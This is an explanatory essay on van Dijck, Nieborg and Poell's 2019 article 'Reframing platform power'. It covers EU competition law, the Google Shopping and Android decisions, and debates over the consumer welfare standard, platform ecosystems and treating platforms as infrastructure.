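# "Reframing platform power" (2019) by José van Dijck, David Nieborg and Thomas Poell

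## The article and the competition law it addresses

*Reframing platform power* (2019), by José van Dijck, David Nieborg and Thomas Poell, is an article about the power of large technology companies and the concepts that European law uses to judge it. The companies are Google (with its parent, Alphabet), Amazon, Facebook, Apple and Microsoft. The authors are media scholars at Utrecht University, the University of Toronto and the University of Amsterdam, respectively. Internet Policy Review, a journal of internet regulation, published the article on 30 June 2019 in a special issue, "Transnational materialities", for which van Dijck was one of two guest editors. The authors criticize regulators for examining these companies one at a time, in one market at a time, and considering only the effects on consumers. They want regulators to consider citizens, the whole system of linked platforms, and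 platforms as infrastructure.

The article makes a conceptual argument and presents no new data. The authors reread two decisions against Google by the European Commission, the EU's executive body, and draw on work by lawyers, economists and media scholars to identify what the decisions leave out. This kind of argument can show that a legal concept misses something, but it cannot measure how much harm results. The authors also write that exploring specific regulatory instruments is beyond their "scope and expertise".

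The article takes its definition of a platform from *The Platform Society*, a 2018 book by van Dijck, Poell and Martijn de Waal. The book defines a platform as a programmable digital service that organises interactions between different kinds of users and collects, processes and monetises their data. Google Search and app stores fit this definition. A street market also brings buyers and sellers together, but it is not a platform because it does not depend on data. The article shares the book's concern with public values, meaning the values a society wants its institutions to uphold, such as privacy, fairness, accountability and democratic control.

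### How an abuse-of-dominance case works

Both Google decisions rest on Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which forbids companies to abuse a dominant position in a market. This rule is part of what EU officials call antitrust, a word Americans use for competition law more generally. The Commission shares enforcement with national competition authorities, under parallel powers that the European Commission (2026) traces to a 2003 regulation.

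A case can start with a complaint or on the Commission's own initiative. According to the European Commission's *Competition* (2021), a short factsheet on the procedure, the first task is to define the relevant market, because a company can be dominant only in a particular market. The product market includes all products that consumers regard as substitutes, given their characteristics, price and use. The geographic market is the area in which competitive conditions are much the same. These definitions matter a great deal, since a company with nine tenths of a narrow market may have a small share of a wide one.

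Next, the European Commission must show that the company is dominant, meaning it has enough economic strength to act to an appreciable extent independently of competitors, customers and consumers. Under its *Guidelines on the application of Article 102 of the Treaty* (2026), a very large market share over a sustained period, in particular one of 50% or more, is in itself evidence of dominance, except in exceptional circumstances. Dominance is generally unlikely below 40%. The Commission also considers how hard it would be for a rival to enter the market or expand, and control of data that others cannot replicate can count as a barrier.

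Dominance is lawful, but a dominant company has a "special responsibility" not to distort competition. The Commission must therefore also show abuse, such as selling at a loss to drive out a rival or refusing to supply an input that competitors cannot do without. The company can argue that its conduct was objectively justified. To proceed, the Commission sends the company a statement of objections setting out its case, and the company may see the file, reply in writing and ask for a hearing. The commissioners then adopt a decision. Any fine starts from a percentage of the company's annual sales of the product concerned, up to 30%, multiplied by the length of the infringement, and cannot exceed 10% of the company's total annual turnover. The company can appeal to the General Court, which may cancel, reduce or increase the fine, and then to the Court of Justice on questions of law only.

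Lawyers call a penalty of this sort *ex post* because it follows proof of an infringement. An *ex ante* rule imposes a duty before anyone has shown harm, as a building code does. The distinction is not absolute, because an Article 102 decision also orders the company to stop the infringement and to avoid equivalent conduct in future. But that order binds one company, covers one kind of conduct, and comes only after a long investigation. Van Dijck, Nieborg and Poell raise the distinction only in their conclusion, where they note that legal scholars have called for *ex ante* measures alongside fines.

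The test of harm is usually called consumer welfare, meaning the benefit that buyers get from a market in price, quality, choice and innovation. Van Dijck and colleagues write that competition law in both the United States and Europe has rested on this test since the 1970s, though some scholars dispute this for the EU. In its 2026 guidelines, the European Commission interprets the term broadly, counting privacy protection as an aspect of quality and all direct and indirect users of a product, including manufacturers and retailers, as consumers. A shop that buys advertising from Google is therefore a consumer. So is a pupil whose school runs on Google software, but only as a user of the product, whereas van Dijck and colleagues are interested in the pupil as a pupil.

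### Multi-sided platforms and free services

Platforms make the first step of this procedure difficult. Most of those in the article are multi-sided, meaning that they serve two or more groups, each of which makes the service more valuable to the other. *Platformisation* (2019), by Poell, Nieborg and van Dijck, gives the games console as an early example from economics. Players want a console with many games, and publishers want to write for a console with many players. Publishers are complementors, which are businesses or workers that depend on a platform to reach users. App developers, newspapers and drivers are other examples. Economists call the attraction between the groups an indirect network effect, and it tends to favour whichever platform is already large.

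In the standard test for defining a market, officials imagine a single seller controlling all the products in a candidate market and ask whether it would profit from a small, lasting price rise, normally 5 to 10%. Suppose 100 buyers each buy one unit at €10, and each unit costs €6 to make, for a profit of €400. At €10.50 the seller earns €4.50 a unit, so the rise is profitable if at least 89 buyers stay. If more than 11 would switch to another product, officials add that product to the market and repeat the test.

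A search engine is free to searchers, so a 5% price rise would leave the price at zero. Imagining a small fee doesn't help either, because if searchers left, the service would become less attractive to advertisers, and their leaving would change the platform's income again. In its *Commission Notice on the definition of the relevant market* (2024), the European Commission accepts that the test is difficult to apply here but insists that a free product can still have a market. Officials can look instead at what a service does, what people use it for and how hard it is to switch. They can also replace the price rise with a small, lasting fall in quality and ask who would go elsewhere. The Commission reasoned in this way about app stores in its Android decision, and the General Court later accepted the method without requiring a precise measure of the fall, which leaves more to judgement than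 a price calculation does.

Officials must also choose whether to treat the platform as one market or give each side its own. The Commission put job seekers and recruiters into a single market when Microsoft bought LinkedIn, but in a case about Mastercard it separated the banks that issue cards from those that serve shops. Where no money changes hands, officials also need to adapt how they measure market share, and may count visits, as in the Shopping case, or downloads, as in the Android case.

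The 2024 notice came after the article, but the two Google decisions that the notice uses as examples came before it. So the Commission had already begun to change its framework when van Dijck, Nieborg and Poell wrote that regulators had "squeezed" multi-sided platforms into an older one. They partly concede this, writing that on a generous reading the Commission understood that price means little where services are free and data are the main currency.

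### The two Google decisions

Google entered comparison shopping in 2004 with Froogle, later called Google Shopping, which lets people compare products and prices across online retailers. It did poorly at first; an internal document from 2006 contains the phrase "Froogle simply doesn't work". According to the European Commission's *Antitrust* (2017), the press release on the decision, Google began in 2008 to place its own service at or near the top of its search results. It ranked rival services with its ordinary search algorithms, which included criteria that demoted them, but exempted its own service. Even the highest-ranked rival appeared on average only on page four. Lawyers now call favoring one's own service in this way self-preferencing.

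The Commission argued that Google had used its dominance in one market, general internet search, to stifle competition in another. Google's share of search exceeded 90% in most of the countries concerned. Comparison sites depend on traffic, and the ten highest results on the first page drew about 95% of clicks on ordinary results, against about 1% for the first result on page two. The Commission argued that relevance alone did not explain this pattern, because moving the first result down to third place cut its clicks by about half. It also found that traffic to certain rival sites fell suddenly after Google demoted them, by 85% in the United Kingdom and up to 92% in Germany. These falls are better evidence than the 45-fold growth in British traffic to Google's own service, which started from a weak position.

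On 27 June 2017 the Commission fined Google €2,424,495,000, based on Google's comparison-shopping revenue in the 13 countries where the conduct took place. It gave the company 90 days to start treating rival services the same as its own. In its press release, the Commission also described searchers as people "who pay for the service with their data", so it was thinking of data as a price from the start.

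The Android case concerned phones. Google publishes the source code of Android, its mobile operating system, and anyone may modify it. Its app store and other apps are proprietary, and manufacturers that wanted them had to sign contracts. The European Commission's *Antitrust* (2018) describes three restrictions that the Commission found illegal:

- Manufacturers had to pre-install Google Search and the Chrome browser as a condition for licensing the Play Store, Google's app store, which they regarded as a "must-have".
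- Google paid some large manufacturers and network operators to pre-install no search app but its own.
- Manufacturers that wanted to pre-install Google's apps could not sell even one device running a version of Android that Google had not approved. This kept several large manufacturers from selling devices based on Amazon's version, Fire OS.

In this case, the Commission's theory of harm was that Google had used Android to protect its dominance in search as people moved from desktop computers to phones. Users tend to stick with preinstalled apps. In 2016, more than 95% of searches on Android devices went through Google, compared with less than 25% on Windows phones, which came with Microsoft's Bing. The comparison is only suggestive, since people who bought a Windows phone may have already liked Microsoft's services. On 18 July 2018, the Commission fined Google €4,342,865,000 and ordered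 it to end all three practices.

The case depended heavily on how the Commission defined the markets. It found Google dominant in three: general search, app stores for Android, and mobile operating systems available for licence. Apple does not license its system, so the Commission left iPhones out of the last market, which put Google's share above 95%. The Commission also considered competition from Apple, but decided that it constrained Google too little to rule out dominance. iPhones usually cost more, and switching meant losing apps and data. Google was also the default search engine on Apple's devices, so it lost little when a customer left Android.

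The article's account of these cases needs some correction. It dates the Shopping penalty to 2016 throughout, but the Commission's press release is from June 2017. In 2016 the Commission sent Google a second statement of objections, which carries no fine. The article also says that Google forced manufacturers to pre-install apps "when using Android", but Google made this a condition of licensing the Play Store. The restriction on unapproved versions of Android is not mentioned. These problems do not affect the argument, which relies only on the broad outline of each case.

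Its use of "verdicts" is more misleading. The Shopping and Android rulings were administrative decisions by the same body that had investigated Google, and in 2019 both were still open to challenge in court. The Court of Justice gave its final judgment on Shopping in September 2024. It dismissed Google's last appeal on Android in July 2026, as ABC News reported in *Top EU court dismisses Google appeal of $4.5 billion antitrust fine* (2026). The Android fine was by then about €4.1 billion.

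### The authors' standpoint

Van Dijck, Nieborg and Poell call efforts like their reframing "profoundly political and ideological" and state where they stand. They are concerned about European states that want fairness in governance, public accountability and democratic control, yet depend on platforms whose technical design and economics rest, in their view, on American neoliberal and partly libertarian principles. They cite three earlier works for that description of the platforms and offer little argument of their own. Their standpoint determines what they count as a failure of the law. They see the Google cases as two fines that leave most of the company's power over public life untouched, but someone who wants competition law only to keep markets competitive could accept the same facts and see two successful prosecutions.

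## The authors' case for three changes in how platform power is understood

Van Dijck and colleagues start from five worries about platform companies:

- They can endlessly recombine and reuse the data they collect, for example to profile people or to train machine-learning systems.
- They control gateways, such as search engines and app stores, and can steer traffic through them.
- They set the terms for complementors, including advertisers, app developers, newspapers, gig workers and people who rent out their homes.
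- They govern the infrastructure that connects users, who depend on it more and more for everything they do online.
- They can interfere with social and democratic functions, such as elections.

The Google cases dealt with some of these five worries. The Shopping case concerned a gateway, and the Android case concerned the terms Google set for phone manufacturers. Privacy law covers some reuse of data. The authors praise the EU for being active in consumer, competition and privacy law, but they point out that no single framework covers all five.

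This complaint is weak on its own, because carmakers also answer to separate laws on safety, pollution and employment, and few people conclude that they escape the law. The authors need to show why the separate laws, taken together, still miss something. Van Dijck offers a reason in *Reflections on creating responsible digital societies in Europe*, an essay from around 2018. Lawmakers have traditionally separated infrastructure from the sectors that use it, but platform companies move data between the two and from one sector to another. A competition authority may study a software supplier, and an inspectorate may study the schools it supplies, without either asking what happens when the schools can no longer run without that supplier.

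### From consumer welfare to citizen wellbeing

Van Dijck, Nieborg and Poell argue that regulators cannot separate people's roles as shoppers, voters, patients and workers online. One person often fills all of these roles through the same company's services, and the company can combine the data from them. Google, for example, sells advertising and helps people find both products and the news they need to make informed democratic decisions. The authors ask whether a company may use what it learned from someone's shopping to send that person political advertisements. Even if consumer law protects readers as "consumers" of news, a test of price and quality doesn't settle this question, since the shopping service may be as cheap and as good as before.

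Van Dijck and colleagues use schools as their other main example. They say Google sold Chromebook laptops with its usual services, such as Search and Gmail, and a set of education apps that let schools combine teaching software with performance tracking, analytics and administration. The pupils did not choose the supplier and could not easily switch. The authors ask whether regulators should see pupils as customers or as "a vulnerable group of citizens" who need special protection, and whether educational platforms therefore need different treatment from other platforms. They add that citizens can also be collectives, such as a class or a public school system. This matters because a school system can become dependent on one company even if no individual pupil is worse off.

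The authors point to the many ways a company could link data from different services, but they do not report that Google misused any pupil's data, so the example supports a case for precaution. In her earlier essay, van Dijck went further, suggesting that European states could encourage schools and universities to build their own online course material instead of accepting software from Google and Microsoft in exchange for data about children.

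The authors infer from these examples that consumer welfare is too narrow a test. They think most regulators focus on short-term harms, such as discriminatory prices or restricted access, and pay little attention to long-term effects on privacy, surveillance, social profiling and access to accurate information. They want regulators to judge platforms by citizen wellbeing, which includes people's interests in all their roles. They concede that other laws, such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), may address some of these harms, but argue that each law still covers people in only one role. Van Dijck's *Governing trust in European platform societies* (2021) describes the same change over time. Around 2000, people worried mainly about privacy, security and accuracy for individual consumers. As platforms spread into more of society, collective values such as non-discrimination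 and democratic control became more prominent.

The authors also think regulators could learn from the companies. They report that in July and August 2018, Apple removed four podcasts by Infowars, the outlet of the American conspiracy theorist Alex Jones, for breaking its rules on hate speech. Google shut down the Infowars YouTube channel, Facebook removed four pages, Amazon stopped endorsing products from Jones's companies, and other services followed. The authors conclude that the companies had recognized their users' civic role and felt some collective responsibility for the system they share.

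These facts make it hard to draw the conclusion about civic role. "Reframing platform power" says that public outcry prompted the companies to change, and van Dijck later mentioned pressure from governments and advertisers. A company that removes hate speech to keep its advertisers may still be thinking only of its customers. The episode is better evidence that the companies hold power jointly. If only one of them had removed Infowars, it would still have had the others, but a publisher that loses all of them within weeks may have few ways left to reach a large audience.

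### From single companies to an integrated platform ecosystem

Some observers of the Google decisions asked why the Commission had fined Google for steering shoppers to its own service but left Amazon alone, though Amazon is a much larger force in online retail. Others asked why it had not investigated Apple, which also bundles its phones, operating system and app store. The Commission could answer both by bringing more cases of this kind. Van Dijck, Nieborg and Poell argue that even a full set of such cases would miss the part of the companies' power that comes from their relations with one another.

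Economists already study markets with a few large companies. In 2019 the authors described a duopoly of Google and Facebook in online advertising, another of Google and Apple in app stores, and a "triopoly" of Amazon, Google and Microsoft in cloud computing. Experts disagree about what this means. The economist Diane Coyle sees intense rivalry in each segment, but involving only one, two or three of the Big Five. Nicolas Petit, a competition lawyer, thinks the rivalry is vigorous enough to keep digital markets healthy. Without trying to settle the dispute, the authors argue that neither monopoly nor oligopoly fully describes companies that compete in one segment and cooperate in another.

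Their example of cooperation is Facebook's data sharing. In December 2018 the New York Times reported that Facebook had for years given selected companies access to private user profiles. These included Spotify and two of Facebook's largest rivals, Amazon and Microsoft, the owner of Bing. Such an arrangement can change what each company knows about people without immediately changing market shares or involving a merger for a competition authority to review. Facebook also extends its reach through its like button and log-in, which other websites and apps carry.

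The links between Facebook, Google and Uber are more complicated. People could once order an Uber taxi in Facebook's Messenger. Google owned shares in Uber and had long offered a similar link in Google Maps, but quietly removed it in June 2018. The authors think it did so to attract customers from Uber's competitors. Facebook reaches iPhone users through Apple's App Store, where Messenger and Instagram were among the most downloaded apps even though they compete with Apple's own.

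The authors reject a fixed taxonomy of platforms and their connections, which they say would be "at best momentary". A map of these connections made in May 2018 would have been out of date by July. In the blog post *Die Plattform als Pizza*, Van Dijck (2017) had called for a precise taxonomy that could guide legislators as they updated competition law. Her research group then tried to map the American platforms and found it extremely difficult because the platforms kept changing.

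The authors propose looking instead for patterns of dependency, the recurring ways in which platforms, users and complementors come to rely on one another. They name four ways in which a company can gain an unfair advantage from these patterns: acting as a gatekeeper that decides who gets access, locking users in by making it hard to leave, subsidizing one service with income from another, and combining data that rivals hold only in part. These patterns can outlast any one partnership. Uber lost a link in Google Maps, for example, but its app still had to go through Apple's and Google's app stores. However, a pattern is harder to write into law than a list, because a statute has to specify whom it binds.

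*Analyzing Platform Power*, an October 2019 conference paper by Nieborg, van Dijck and Poell, made the approach more concrete by distinguishing five levels at which power operates. The lowest level is individual users and developers, who usually have power only in large numbers. Next come services, such as an app store, that gather these individuals into populations. Above them are the ecosystems of single companies, then the American and Chinese ecosystems, and finally the global one. The authors argue that earlier research had mostly skipped the level of services, and their remaining change applies to that level.

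### From markets to societal infrastructure

Van Dijck and colleagues define an infrastructural platform service as a point in the ecosystem through which companies manage, process, store and channel data, and on which many other services, complementors and users depend. Examples include search engines, app stores, social networks, advertising systems, cloud computing, and payment and log-in services. The authors distinguish these services from digital infrastructure, such as data centres and communication satellites, but admit that the boundary is blurring. For example, cloud providers rent out machines in data centres, but their product looks to the customer like a platform service.

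Van Dijck, Nieborg and Poell put the number of infrastructural services at about seventy, a figure from *The Platform Society*. In *Governando sociedades digitais* (2022), the Portuguese translation of a 2020 article, van Dijck gives the same figure for the services that the Big Five operate. In the essay from around 2018, she put it at about one hundred. The difference suggests that both numbers only roughly indicate scale and that neither could serve as a legal list.

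The count is also unstable because the authors call a service infrastructural based on its function among other services, so the label can change. Bing does the same job as Google Search but has a much weaker claim to the label, because it handles only about 7% of European searches by the article's figures. Nieborg and colleagues illustrate the point with Apple's App Store. Apple also issues special licences that let businesses distribute apps to their own employees outside the store. In early 2019, journalists found that Facebook and Google had misused these licences, and that makers of gambling and pornography apps had used them to get around Apple's rules. So even two of the world's most powerful companies depended on Apple for access to iPhone users.

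The authors give two reasons to talk about infrastructure as well as markets. The first is economic, since a company that controls a gateway has leverage over all the transactions that pass through it. The second is that some platforms now affect elections, public debate and entire sectors such as health and education. The authors cite Jean-Christophe Plantin and other scholars, who compare today's platform companies to the railroad, telephone and electricity monopolies of the late nineteenth and twentieth centuries. Governments often imposed public obligations in those industries. The authors note that governments had no part in designing the platform ecosystem, and that public institutions joined it only after market forces had shaped it.

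#### Google Search as an example

The authors examine Google's search engine in some detail. In 2019 Google handled about 90% of online searches in Europe, and many businesses depended on it to be seen. Many of the same businesses also rely on two of Google's advertising services, AdSense and Google Marketing Platform. A small shoe shop, for example, needs a good position in the ordinary results and may also pay Google for an advertisement beside them. Because Google decides how visible the shop is for free and also sells it more visibility, it may have a motive to make the free results less useful.

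Google promises to keep ordinary and paid results separate and to rank neutrally. The authors take this promise as a partial admission that Search has a special status but, given the Shopping case, they doubt that people should trust it. The case is good evidence that Google favored its own service, but weaker evidence that advertising sales affect the ordinary ranking, which the authors present only as a potential problem.

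The authors conclude that regulators could let a search engine remain a near-monopoly if they treat it as infrastructure. This could mean putting a "firewall" around the search engine to keep its ranking neutral. Legal scholars had earlier proposed firewalls between whole types of business, such as hardware makers and content producers. The authors' firewall would surround only Google Search and leave the rest of Alphabet in place. Other services, including Alphabet's own, could then rely on the search engine. An independent body would oversee how transparently Google uses algorithms and processes data. The authors expect the measure to affect Alphabet's business model deeply, but think it could be less drastic than breaking up the company.

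Regulators break up a company in the hope that its parts, or new rivals, will compete. With a firewall, they accept that most people will use one search engine and restrict what its owner can do with that position, much as governments treat a privately owned water company. Legal scholars disagree about whether the law permits this treatment of platforms. According to the authors, some consider it legally impossible to turn private companies into utilities, while others prefer to keep the benefits of a monopoly and limit its use of power. The authors call the choice political.

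Van Dijck, Nieborg and Poell leave open the most important details of the firewall, which determine how drastic the proposal is. Advertising pays for Google Search, so a complete financial separation would remove the search engine's income. A narrower version might only stop Google from combining search data with advertising data, or might require it to rank its own services by the same rules as everyone else's. The Commission had already ordered equal treatment for comparison shopping in 2017, so an equal-ranking rule would mainly extend that order to other services and add permanent supervision.

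Van Dijck, Nieborg and Poell do not think one rule would suit every infrastructural service. Neutrality makes sense for a search engine, but a social network also distributes news, which raises the question of whether it should be liable for content as a publisher is. Some services may need to be regulated as utilities, while others could remain private services under lighter rules. The authors argue that elected governments must decide this at local, national and EU level, perhaps through organizations that balance the interests of the state, business and civil society.

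### The platform tree

In *Ver a Floresta por suas Árvores* (2022), the Portuguese translation of "Seeing the forest for the trees" (2021), van Dijck illustrates the infrastructural argument by comparing the platform ecosystem to a tree. The roots are digital infrastructure, such as cables, satellites, data centres and the protocols that direct internet traffic. The trunk is what she calls intermediary platforms, including search engines, social networks, app stores and payment services. The branches are applications in particular sectors, such as health, education, news and transport.

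In the 2017 blog post, van Dijck had compared the platform system to a pizza with a ready-made American crust and local toppings. She admitted that this did little to explain why the makers of the crust had power over those who added the toppings. The trunk of the tree is meant to explain this. Many public and private organizations operate in the roots and branches, but the Big Five dominate the trunk, and data moving between the roots and branches have to pass through it. Other scholars describe the same system as a "stack" of layers. Van Dijck objects that a stack suggests separate pieces piled in no particular order, whereas some platforms control what happens above and below them.

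She describes three processes that enlarge the trunk. One is vertical integration, in which a company extends its control up or down the tree. Apple reserved the iPhone's contactless payment chip for Apple Pay, so rival payment services could not use it. The Chromebook is an example of upward integration. When a school uses Google's education software with its log-in and search, data that pupils produce in a public institution flow into a private company's system. The 2019 article had raised the question of whether pupils are customers or citizens, and the tree also shows where their data go.

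The second process, which she calls infrastructuralization, widens the trunk as intermediary platforms become services that others can hardly avoid. The Big Five depend on one another here too. Apple built its iCloud storage on Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services, and Facebook needs Apple's and Google's app stores. The third process is expansion across sectors. In 2018 Amazon launched software for searching medical records, bought the online pharmacy PillPack, and joined two other companies in a venture to offer health insurance to 1.2 million employees. The worry is that Amazon could connect what it learns in each sector, as well as earn money there.

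The tree also changes the authors' vocabulary. Most of what they called infrastructural services in 2019 is now in the trunk as intermediary platforms, while cloud computing lies somewhere between trunk and roots. Van Dijck suggests that lawmakers could require cloud services to be neutral and open if they classify them as digital infrastructure, but could make them liable for content if they classify them as intermediaries. She leaves open whether intermediaries should have their own legal status. The authors had set aside a taxonomy of individual platforms, but van Dijck reintroduced a simpler one with three levels. It is easier to base laws on, but it fits less well with the idea that a service's function depends on its relations with others.

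Van Dijck proposes a broader remedy than the firewall. She pictures the American ecosystem as a giant sequoia and the Chinese one as bamboo, both with very tall trunks. A European tree would be decentralized, with points at every level where users could switch platforms and decide what happens to their data. This would require companies to make their services compatible and let people take their data with them. She cites Solid, a project by the web's inventor, Tim Berners-Lee, as a design that gives users this control.

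### Recommendations and stated limits

"Reframing platform power" closes with three recommendations. The authors want academics and policymakers to begin with case studies of particular services, such as search engines, app stores, social networks, online advertising and retail. These studies should provide evidence that the article lacks about who holds power over whom, how companies compete and cooperate at the same time, and which services should be treated as societal infrastructure.

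They also want the EU, national governments and cities to agree on shared principles for governing platforms. They report that Amsterdam and Barcelona were already designing policies to help them negotiate with companies such as Google and Airbnb. Finally, they recommend harmonizing competition and consumer law with the rules on privacy, media and net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic equally. They call this a first step towards an integrated approach but do not explain which law should prevail when two conflict.

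The authors decline to design legal instruments. They also acknowledge in a footnote that "ecosystem", their central image, is a "notoriously vague" metaphor that tends to make social arrangements look natural. Companies choose to buy rivals, sign contracts and write rules for app developers, whereas a forest can grow without anyone planning it. The tree image has the same drawback, and van Dijck acknowledges that it is only a metaphor.

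## Objections to the argument and attempts to apply it

The main objections come from a wider debate about how to regulate platforms, and some are older than the article. Defenders of the consumer welfare standard think competition law should pursue only economic aims. Others doubt that the large companies are as dominant as people assume, or that anyone could investigate a whole ecosystem.

### The defence of consumer welfare

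Van Dijck and colleagues write that consumer welfare is "inadequate to account for citizens' wellbeing" and cite two works in support. One of these, *The Misguided Assault on the Consumer Welfare Standard in the Age of Platform Markets* (2019), by Douglas Melamed, an American antitrust lawyer, and Nicolas Petit, defends the consumer welfare standard. Melamed and Petit think the standard can deal with the economic problems that platforms create, and that the proposed replacements would make enforcement worse. They agree that the standard leaves out harm to the political process, but consider this a strength because they want other laws to deal with such harm. Their paper therefore supports the claim that consumer welfare leaves out some of what citizens care about, but not the claim that regulators need a broader test.

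Melamed and Petit write mainly about American law. They stress that consumer welfare is the goal of antitrust law, not a rule that judges apply directly. A plaintiff generally has to show that a company behaved anticompetitively, that its market power grew or was likely to grow, and that the behavior was the cause. Nobody has to prove that prices rose, so the standard can cover several harms that its critics say it misses:

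- In the government's case against Microsoft, an appeals court condemned practices that threatened to keep out new rivals and slow innovation, although they had nothing to do with price.
- In 2010 the US Justice Department sued Google, Apple, Adobe and other companies for agreeing not to recruit one another's engineers. The direct victims were workers.
- Users of free services pay with time, attention and data, which officials could in principle value. In 2017 Facebook earned $20.21 per user, and Melamed and Petit put its costs at about $3.96, so they estimate that a user's data were worth at most $16.25 a year to the company.

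The Facebook estimate is of limited use because it measures what data is worth to the company. A user's loss may range from nothing to far more than $16.25, depending on how much they mind being profiled.

Melamed and Petit admit that successful cases about innovation alone, or about the power of buyers such as employers, are rare. They attribute this to the difficulty of proving harm, such as the loss of a product that was never launched. The consumer welfare standard would allow judges to change the rules of evidence, for example by presuming that a dominant platform's purchase of a promising start-up is harmful unless the company shows otherwise. Melamed and Petit also criticize the Supreme Court's 2018 ruling in favor of American Express, which they think made harm on a two-sided platform needlessly hard to prove. A defender of the consumer welfare standard can therefore still want stricter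 enforcement.

They argue that broader aims would make the law less predictable. A single economic goal limits what officials and judges can do. If the law had several conflicting goals, officials and judges could choose among them almost freely, companies would find it harder to know what was legal, and rivals would have more reason to lobby for intervention. Suppose a merger made school software cheaper but left schools more dependent on one supplier. An authority that had to protect citizen wellbeing would need to weigh the saving against the dependence, and "Reframing platform power" does not explain how.

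European lawyers have a similar worry. *Forget about consumer welfare* (2018), a competition lawyer's post on Chilling Competition, calls the fight over the standard "just a proxy war". It argues that the real division is between people who want legal precedent, mainstream economics and judicial review to constrain the authorities and people who want to give the authorities more discretion. Petit has since defended the standard again, with Lazar Radic, in *The Superiority of the Consumer Welfare Standard* (2024).

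The best reply is that some harms are covered by no other law, or only by a weak one. Broulík, in *Harm to Workers in EU Competition Law*, points out that EU competition authorities rarely act against employers' market power, and suggests that the predominance of consumer welfare may be one reason. Harm to workers sometimes harms consumers too, but it can also leave them unaffected or better off. For example, a delivery platform that used its power to cut couriers' pay might pass some of the saving on to customers. Melamed and Petit would answer that the consumer welfare standard, properly understood, can protect everyone who trades with a company, including its workers. That reading would cover the couriers, but it makes "consumer" a misleading name for the people the law protects, and it still leaves out pupils whose school chose the supplier.

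Some competition lawyers go further. In *Value extraction and institutions in digital capitalism*, Lianos (2023) argues that the usual analysis assumes a "representative consumer", although real consumers differ greatly in tastes and money. He also thinks that workers, users and suppliers help create the value of a digital ecosystem, so the law should consider them as well as shareholders and buyers. Lianos, who has worked at Greece's competition authority, takes a position close to that of "Reframing platform power". His approach also makes decisions harder, because officials must weigh the interests of each additional group against everyone else's.

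### What European competition law protects

Van Dijck and colleagues date Europe's reliance on consumer welfare too early, to the 1970s. According to *Is the Consumer Welfare Obsolete?* (2021), the European Commission began in 2005 to advocate a test based solely on the net effect on consumers, and the Court of Justice was reluctant to adopt it.

The judgments also give competition law a broader purpose. In *Continental Can* (1973), a case about a packaging company, the Court of Justice held that the ban on abuse covers conduct that hurts consumers indirectly by damaging the structure of competition. In a 2009 case about the drug company GlaxoSmithKline, it said that competition law protects competitors, consumers and competition as such. *Advantages and Disadvantages of Competition Welfare Standards* (2023), a note to the OECD from the European consumer organisation BEUC, cites both judgments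 among many others. Ezrachi's *The Goals of EU Competition Law and the Digital Economy* (2018), a paper commissioned by BEUC, includes fairness, economic freedom, plurality, democracy and the integration of European markets among the goals to consider.

In *Consumer Welfare in EU Competition Law* (2015), Daskalova asked what officials mean by "consumer welfare". Economists often equate it with consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers would have paid and what they do pay. Someone who would have paid €15 for a €10 app has a surplus of €5. Daskalova found no support in the Commission's guidelines or the Court's judgments for a test based on the surplus of final buyers, though she thought the wording of a 2012 judgment, Post Danmark, might signal a change. Van Dijck and colleagues cite her among the scholars who want broader legal concepts, but her findings suggest that EU law had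 not fully adopted the narrow concept.

Consumer welfare is still central to competition law. The General Court said in 2006 that the ultimate purpose of the rules is to increase "the well-being of consumers". In *Bellamy Lecture*, Vickers (2024), a former head of Britain's Office of Fair Trading, called the standard "arguably *the* guiding principle" of competition law and policy. "Reframing platform power" gives too simple a description, but it is right that the standard is influential.

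The General Court came closest to considering citizen wellbeing in its 2022 judgment on Android. It said that people had an interest in being able to use search engines other than Google, including ones with better privacy, and that this choice was both good for innovation and necessary for "plurality in a democratic society". However, the judges said this after finding, using ordinary competition analysis, that Google had kept competitors from reaching users. They did not decide whether harm to democracy alone would make conduct unlawful.

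European judges have recognized several aims of competition law for about fifty years, so "Reframing platform power" exaggerates how narrow the law was. Their rulings have not led to the free-for-all that Melamed and Petit fear, though Melamed and Petit do think that EU procedure makes mistaken interventions more likely. BEUC welcomes the flexibility of EU law but warns that expanding consumer welfare to cover public policy in general could make enforcement political and leave authorities unsure when to intervene.

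Natali Helberger, a professor of information law in Amsterdam, shares van Dijck, Nieborg and Poell's worry about democracy but would use a different branch of law. *The Political Power of Platforms* (2020) focuses on "opinion power", the ability to influence what people think and how they form their views. Media law already treats this as a danger in its own right. Germany, for instance, restricts how much of the television audience one owner can reach, regardless of the effect on prices. Helberger also warns that governments may increase platforms' power by asking them to police misinformation, because this confirms the companies' role in deciding what people see. She would rather disperse that power. On her argument, the removal of Infowars, which van Dijck and colleagues saw as civic responsibility, looks more like an exercise of opinion power. But media law would do little for businesses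 that depend on platforms for customers, such as a shoe shop that relies on Google.

### Rivalry, dominance and boundaries

Petit also disagrees with van Dijck, Nieborg and Poell about the companies themselves, whose rivalry he considers healthy. In 2016 he called them "moligopolists", a blend of monopoly and oligopoly, because a company may have a near-monopoly in one segment and still compete with the other giants in many others. Someone who looked only at search would miss the competition that Google faces elsewhere. Petit therefore agrees with "Reframing platform power" that looking at a single market can mislead, but he draws the opposite conclusion from the wider view.

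The disagreement depends partly on whose position one considers. Rivalry among the largest platform companies may keep them inventing new products, and it may eventually bring down one that seems secure. It does less for complementors in the meantime. For example, a shop that Google ranks badly gains nothing from Google's competition with Amazon in cloud computing.

Jonathan Barnett, an American law professor, doubts that many platforms are dominant in the first place. In *Illusions of Dominance?*, he challenges the common belief that network effects and switching costs push platform markets towards monopoly. He argues that a leading platform can exercise market power only under much more demanding conditions than this belief implies, and that the evidence of such power in food delivery and cloud computing is unpersuasive. Food delivery might be competitive because a customer can keep several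 apps on one phone and a restaurant can take orders from all of them.

Barnett's cloud example is a real challenge to van Dijck, Nieborg and Poell, who describe the market as a triopoly and treat cloud computing as infrastructure. But competition for new customers does not necessarily help existing ones. Several cloud companies may bid for a hospital's contract, and five years later the hospital may find it very expensive to leave the winner. We can also learn little from his two sectors about search or Android app stores, where the Commission found much stronger evidence of dominance.

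Even someone who accepts the paper's account of power can object on practical grounds that an ecosystem with no boundaries is impossible to investigate. If everything connects to everything else, an investigator has no obvious reason to include one company and leave out another. Officials use market definition to decide whose sales to count and whose documents to request, and courts take it seriously. In Continental Can, the Court of Justice accepted the Commission's broad reading of the law but annulled its decision because the Commission had not defined the market properly.

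### The study of video advertising

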